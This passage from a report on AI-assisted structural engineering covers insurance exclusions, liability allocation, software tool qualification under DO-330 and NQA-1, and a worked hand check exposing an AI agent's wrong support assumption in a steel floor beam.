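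An AI agent that writes the input for a structural model would fall within that definition. An ordinary solver would not, because it is not trained on data, and there are arguments for and against including a surrogate model. The exclusion should make little difference to most design error claims, because engineers' general liability policies commonly exclude professional services already. It could matter more to a contractor or building owner whose general liability policy would otherwise have paid after a collapse.

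The US insurer W. R. Berkley, however, drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. It excludes claims arising from the actual or alleged use of AI by any person or entity. A firm with that wording in its policy could lose cover because a subcontractor used AI without telling the firm.

Insurers add such exclusions to individual policies, so engineers need to read their own. A professional policy that does not mention AI will normally cover a negligent design whichever tool the engineer used. But these policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, even if the engineer did the work earlier, so an exclusion added at renewal in 2027 could remove cover for a design sealed in 2026. A firm should avoid promising clients that its AI-produced work is free of errors, because professional policies generally cover negligence and not guarantees.

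### Blame and control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators although an indicator light had led them to think that an open valve was closed.

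Elish chose her cases to illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how common it is. The prosecution of the physicists in Panama partly fits the pattern. The program gave them no warning, but they had time to check the doses by hand. An engineer also has more control than a plant operator has in an emergency, because the engineer can take days over a calculation and refuse to seal it. The engineer has less control if the employer chooses the AI system and allows three hours for each design.

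The opposite argument is that certification works because one person is accountable. An engineer who must answer for a failure has a strong reason to ask awkward questions and the power to stop the project. Having a single signer also keeps responsibility from being spread across several people. In *AI won't sink A&E firms. Poor governance will*, an article for the insurance industry, Lucas (2026) says the seal keeps human accountability at the centre of every design decision, and suggests that firms can turn this into a competitive advantage.

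Both arguments are right about part of the problem. In the experiments with teams of AI agents, making one agent responsible for safety helped, but that agent also had permission to change any file. An engineer who signs alone likewise needs the authority and time to do the job. Before blaming an engineer, a court or licensing board should ask whether a reasonable check would have found the error, whether the firm allowed time for that check, and whether the engineer could realistically have refused to sign.

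### Ways to divide the cost

How the law divides liability also determines whether the injured person gets paid. Suppose the tenant's losses are $4 million, and a court finds the engineer 60% at fault and the vendor 40%. The engineer's firm has $2 million of insurance and no other money.

| Rule | Firm's insurer pays | Vendor pays | Tenant goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor is immune | $2.0 million | Nothing | $2.0 million |
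| Each pays only its own share | $2.0 million | $1.6 million | $0.4 million |
| Either can be made to pay everything | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | Nothing |
| Vendor pays and the engineer does not | Nothing | $4.0 million | Nothing |

The RISE Act would come close to the first rule, which gives vendors little financial reason to fix errors. The AI LEAD Act could produce the last rule. A court would have to dismiss the user from a claim under the bill if the developer was in court and able to pay, unless the user had substantially modified the product or deliberately misused it. An engineer who had only failed to check the result would qualify for dismissal, though an ordinary negligence claim under state law would probably remain.

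The third rule is the safest for the tenant, but a vendor may have to pay for an engineer's mistake because the engineer has too little insurance. Vendors might respond by raising prices or forbidding structural calculations in their terms of use. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, has published two model bills for US states. One would treat frontier models as products and allow courts to apply the third rule to the companies in a model's supply chain. The other would make developers strictly liable and void any contract that forced someone else to cover their liability.

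A fair division of liability would depend on what each party could have prevented. The firm should pay when its engineers fail to make reasonable checks, because it sets their deadlines and buys their tools. An engineer who seals work without directing it should be held personally responsible, mainly through action against their licence. The vendor should pay, with no cap on its liability, when it knows about a serious error and does not tell its customers. That rule would have given both Timberline and the maker of SeisVision a strong reason to warn every customer, which would have cost them very little.

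This is harder to apply to a language model, which may leave out a load in one run and include it in the next, so there may be no single bug to report. But a vendor selling a model for structural work can measure how often the model makes such errors, publish the rate, and tell customers when an update raises it.

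## Checking an AI-produced calculation before certifying it

A published error rate would help an engineer choose between AI systems, but it would not show whether a particular calculation is wrong. The engineer therefore needs both some assurance about the tool and a direct check of the result. Aviation and nuclear engineers have long had formal rules on how far to trust software, and a language model that changes without notice cannot meet several of them.

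### What aviation and nuclear rules require of a tool

In aviation, tool qualification is a formal demonstration that engineers can rely on a software tool for a stated use. Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, explains that developers of aircraft software must qualify a tool when they use it to meet a safety objective without verifying its output. The rules are in DO-330, a standard from 2011.

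The amount of evidence needed depends on what the tool could do wrong and how much damage the aircraft software could do. Aviation grades software from A to E by the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*). A tool that writes part of level A software could insert an error, so it has to meet the strictest of five qualification levels. A tool that only looks for errors might miss one, and it usually has to meet only the least strict level.

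*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) describes how a tool's user and developer share the work of qualifying it. The user writes down what the tool must do, checks that the list is complete, and tests the tool in the environment where people will use it. At all but the lowest qualification level, the developer must document every function of the tool. The qualification applies to one use in one project, so a firm cannot simply carry it over to the next.

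DO-330 covers tools that help produce software, not structural analysis, but it is also meant for other industries to adopt with their own criteria. By its logic, an AI agent that writes a structural model is a tool that can insert an error, and an AI reviewer is a tool that can miss one.

Under NQA-1, a quality standard for nuclear facilities from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), engineers can either verify a program in advance or verify its results each time they use it. EFCOG (2020), a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reproduces the standard's 2008 wording in a set of audit checklists. To verify a program in advance, they must show that it solves its equations correctly within stated limits for every input, and that those equations give a valid answer to the physical problem. For the trench in Singapore, PLAXIS would have met the first requirement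 and failed the second. Someone must also document, approve and test every change to the software.

ASME has separate standards for simulation in general, which divide verification and validation much as NAFEMS does. Developers can test code against an exact answer only for simple structures, such as Machine Design's example of a cantilever (a beam held at one end), so they also use what the US National Academies call the method of manufactured solutions. The developer invents a deformed shape, calculates the loads that would produce it, gives the program those loads and checks whether it returns the same shape.

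Validation is harder, because good experiments are often unavailable. NAFEMS has written guidelines on using other kinds of evidence, of varying rigour. Barna Szabó, whose company develops engineering software, objects that the ASME standards only require evidence that people carried out the right activities, which does not show that the predictions are reliable enough for the decision. His criticism is fair, and it applies to AI too. A firm could document a thorough test programme for a language model and still seal a beam calculation that assumes the wrong supports.

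### Where a language model falls short

A language model can give different answers to the same question. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, cites a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large model the same prompt 1,000 times. The lab set the model to choose the most likely word at every step, which should have made the answers identical, but it got 80 different answers. The variation came from how the software processed requests in batches, and a modified version gave 1,000 identical answers. Settings that force repeatable answers cut the number of requests a server can handle by about a third, and vendors who host models do not guarantee repeatability. Vendors also change the systems behind their models without announcing it, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*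 (2025).

| Demand | Language model on a vendor's server | Downloaded language model, never updated | Surrogate model, never retrained | Conventional solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same version in every run | Not assured | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same answer to the same input | Not assured | With the right settings | Yes, on suitable hardware | Normally |
| Stated limits for each input | No, because the input is free text | No, for the same reason | Yes, from the range of its training data | Yes |
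| Complete list of functions | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Freezing a model fixes its version and can make its answers repeatable. The Air Current notes that the first efforts to certify machine learning in aviation focus on frozen models. But a frozen language model can make the same mistake every time, and nobody can list everything it might do when given a paragraph of text. A surrogate model for tank walls is easier to qualify because it has a few numerical inputs and a single task.

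Checking is much easier when the language model writes the input for a fixed, qualified solver instead of calculating the forces itself. All of the agent's modelling choices are then in an input file that does not change, and the solver calculates the forces from that file using methods its developers have already tested. The engineer can treat the agent as an untrusted author and check the file. This check is still necessary because the solver's qualification does not cover the file's contents. If the file specifies fixed ends for a beam whose ends can actually rotate, the solver will correctly analyse the beam described in the file, but the forces will be wrong for the real one.

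### How many tests it takes to trust an error rate

A firm that wanted to rely on the agent itself would have to measure how often it is wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

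According to Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, 299 tests without an error show that the error rate is probably below 1%, and 2,995 show that it is probably below 0.1%. If one test finds an error, the firm needs about 4,700 tests to support the 0.1% claim.

The published tests on frames fall well short of this. One system got every run right in SAP2000, but the runs covered only 20 different frames, and repeat runs of the same frame add little evidence. Twenty tests without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

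According to Tan, the bound also holds only if the model's version stays fixed, the reference answers are trustworthy, and the tests resemble the jobs that follow. A firm that tested the model on three thousand floor beams would learn nothing about how it handles a curved tank wall, and a one-off structure like the base of Sleipner A has no similar jobs to sample. After every update to the model, the firm has to start counting tests again. It can rerun its old tests automatically, but they lose their value if the vendor has trained the new version on them.

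Tan adds that a fair comparison with human engineers must use the same jobs. Suppose a firm gives an agent only simple beams, and the agent makes errors in 0.5% of the calculations. The firm's engineers make errors in 2% of all their calculations, but in only 0.2% of those for simple beams. The agent is therefore less reliable than the engineers on the work it does, although its error rate is a quarter of their overall rate.

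### Before reading the results

Few firms could run thousands of representative tests for every version of a model, so the engineer usually has to check each result. The Ship Structure Committee's *Guideline for Evaluation of Finite Elements and Results* (1996) is for reviewers who may not be experts in finite element analysis. It starts with the job specification, then covers the loads and supports, the mesh, and the results. This order suits AI output too, because a wrongly modeled support can make all the later numbers irrelevant.

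In this example, a steel floor beam spans 8 m and carries 20 kN/m. It has the 450 mm deep section from the library example, and bolts through its web connect it to the columns. This connection lets the ends turn almost freely, so engineers treat the beam as simply supported. An AI agent instead models the ends as fixed and reports a force of 80 kN at each support, a largest moment of 107 kNm and a sag of 3.5 mm.

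The engineer should write a short statement of the problem from the drawings and the client's brief before reading the agent's version. For this beam, the statement needs only the span, load, connection type, code of practice, and limits on strength and sag. Comparing the two versions shows where the agent has filled a gap.

The engineer should next check the inputs and units in the solver's input file, because the agent's summary may leave out a choice. A familiar quantity is a good test of the units. The stiffness of steel is about 210,000 newtons per square millimetre, so a file in kilonewtons and metres should show 210 million. The engineer also has to know whether the 20 kN/m load already includes a safety factor, because an agent that wrongly assumes it does will leave the factor out.

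For each support, the engineer should list the movements that the model prevents, then find the part on the drawing that prevents each one. In a flat model, the end of a beam can move up or down, move sideways, or turn. The agent's model prevents all three, but the drawing shows nothing that would stop the ends from turning, so an engineer who checks carefully will find the error. A large model may have hundreds of connections, though, and it is easy to miss one.

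### Testing the numbers

The total load is 20 × 8, or 160 kN, and the two support forces also add up to 160 kN, so the equilibrium check passes. It would also pass for a beam whose ends turn freely. The check is still useful because it can reveal a missing or doubled load, but only if the engineer calculates the total from the drawings. The solver balances the support forces against whatever loads are in the file.

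A hand check of the moment does expose the error. The largest moment in a simply supported beam is at the middle:

wL²/8 = 20 × 8²/8 = 160 kNm

The agent's 107 kNm is wL²/12, the moment at the ends of a fixed beam. A steel beam with 1.5 times the strength this moment requires can resist 160 kNm, so the real moment would use up the entire margin. A concrete beam would do worse. In the agent's model, the moment at the middle is only 53 kNm, so a designer using the same factor would provide enough steel there for 80 kNm, half of what the beam needs.

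The sag exposes the error even more clearly. With ends that turn freely, it is

5wL⁴/(384EI) ≈ 17 mm

where E is the stiffness of steel and I is the beam's second moment of area. For fixed ends the formula is the same without the 5, so the agent's sag is one fifth of the true value. Both figures are below 22 mm, a common limit for a floor of this span, so software that only compared the sag with the limit would accept the wrong model. The engineer has to compare it with an expected value.

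The hand check and the sag reveal the error only because the engineer took the supports from the drawing. Someone who copied the fixed ends from the agent's file would calculate 107 kNm and 3.5 mm by hand, the same values the agent produced.

Refining the mesh would not help here, because a finer model of the wrong beam still gives 107 kNm. Mesh refinement matters more for slabs, walls and curved shells. In a case study of an aluminium wing spar, the main beam inside a wing, Tan decided in advance that the stress must differ by no more than 5% between the medium and fine meshes. In one part of the spar it rose from 183 to 247 newtons per square millimetre. The metal could withstand 469, so the spar appeared to have plenty of strength, but Tan did not pass it because the stress had not settled. The stress may never settle near a sharp corner, as in the Sleipner tricell.

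For structures too complex to check by hand alone, the engineer needs a second method. NQA-1 allows comparison with hand calculations, a similar proven program, or published data. As in an independent check, the engineer should start the second method from the drawings and set the acceptable difference between the results beforehand.

### Codes, missing cases and the record

Even with the right forces, the calculation can overestimate the beam's strength. The top flange of the steel beam is in compression and can buckle sideways, so codes allow the full bending strength only if something, usually the floor slab, holds that flange in place. An agent could quote the right formula and overlook this condition. The engineer should read every clause the calculation cites in the code of practice itself, to confirm that it exists, is current and applies to this structure.

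The engineer also needs to list the cases that the calculation does not cover. Before the floor slab hardens, nothing may be holding the top flange, so the beam could buckle under the weight of the wet concrete. If the beam supported a light roof instead, wind could lift the roof and put the beam's bottom flange in compression. An AI system is useful for suggesting missing cases, because an irrelevant suggestion wastes only a few minutes. But the engineer should write a list first and should not assume that the combined list is complete.

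Finally, the engineer should keep a record that lets someone else follow the work. NQA-1 requires the record to include the purpose of the analysis, the inputs and their sources, the assumptions, the program and its version, and the reasons for thinking that the program suits the problem. For AI-assisted work, the engineer should add the AI model's name and version, the date and the prompts. The engineer must also save the input file and the results, because the same prompts may produce a different analysis model if run again. Besides the checker's confirmations, IStructE's certificate records that the designer has personally checked the work and that a technical manager has reviewed it.

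### What a machine can settle

Software can do some of these checks more reliably than a person. The clearest example is Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its language. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, no matter who or what wrote the proof. But Lean cannot check whether the theorem is the one the mathematician meant to prove, and software that checks engineering calculations has a similar limit.

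| Check | What software can settle | What the engineer must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Whether two documents give the same span and load | Whether the brief is right and complete |
| Inputs and units | Whether the units are consistent | Whether the values describe the real materials |
| Supports | Whether the model has enough supports to stay in place | Whether the real ends can turn |
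| Total load | Whether the totals agree | Whether the total includes every real load |
| Hand check and second method | Whether two results agree within a set limit | Whether both start from the right assumptions |
| Mesh | Whether a result has stopped changing | Which result matters |
| Code clauses | Whether the arithmetic follows the formula | Whether the clause applies |
| Cases not analysed | Whether the calculation covers every case on a list | Whether the list is complete |
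| Record | Whether the files are present and unchanged | Whether the reasons given are sound |

Tan used such a check for the wing spar. An AI model wrote a program to generate the spar's shape, and separate software ran 23 checks on the result. Tan had first tested the checking software on 32 cases, some with deliberate errors, and it gave the expected result every time. The spar's shape passed on the first attempt. This check does not depend on how good the AI model is, because a wrong dimension fails no matter which model produced it.

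Even a reliable check can apply an inadequate rule. Tan expected an unrealistic stress peak where the model clamped the spar, and wrote the stress rule to exclude that area. But the highest remaining stress was at the other end, where the load entered the spar, and the rule did not account for a peak there.

Software cannot determine whether the model matches the real structure, because it has only descriptions to work from. It could compare the agent's beam model with the connections in a digital model of the building and flag the fixed ends. That check would be well worth doing, but the digital model may also be wrong, or the builder may make a different connection. Someone has to inspect the real connection or measure how the beam behaves. Measuring the sag would reveal the error, but only after the beam is in place.

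### How much checking is enough

Under NQA-1, how much verification software needs depends on its complexity, its similarity to proven software and its importance to safety. The standard also rules out "cursory supervisory reviews". Engineers can scale their checks of a calculation in a similar way. For a garden wall or a single floor beam, the engineer can do every applicable check in a few minutes, without a second model. For an ordinary building frame, the engineer should also check by hand the most heavily loaded members and some chosen at random. If a failure could kill many people, or the design is unusual, someone outside the design team should build a separate model.

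Random checks are good at finding repeated errors. If 10% of the members have the wrong properties, checking 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one. But if only one member out of 300 is wrong, the chance is about 7%. The engineer therefore also needs to check quantities that cover the whole structure, such as the total load on each floor.

Sometimes checking costs as much as doing the work. For the 8 m beam, the hand check is almost the entire calculation, so an engineer who does it hardly needs the agent's answer. Tan similarly concludes that AI adds nothing of value when the check merely repeats the calculation. For larger jobs, suppose the work takes m hours without AI, checking the AI's version takes c hours, and the engineer rejects a share r of the results and redoes them without AI. The AI system saves time only if

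c + rm < m

Suppose a frame takes 20 hours to analyse without AI. If checking an AI-produced analysis takes 6 hours, and one in five is rejected and redone without AI, the average is 10 hours, which is half the time. If the structure is unfamiliar and the checks take 16 hours, the average is 20 hours and AI saves no time. The engineer would then do better to build the model directly, and would probably understand it more fully. Firms should work this out before they quote a fee, because a fee based on 6 hours of checking puts pressure on the engineer to stop after 6 hours.
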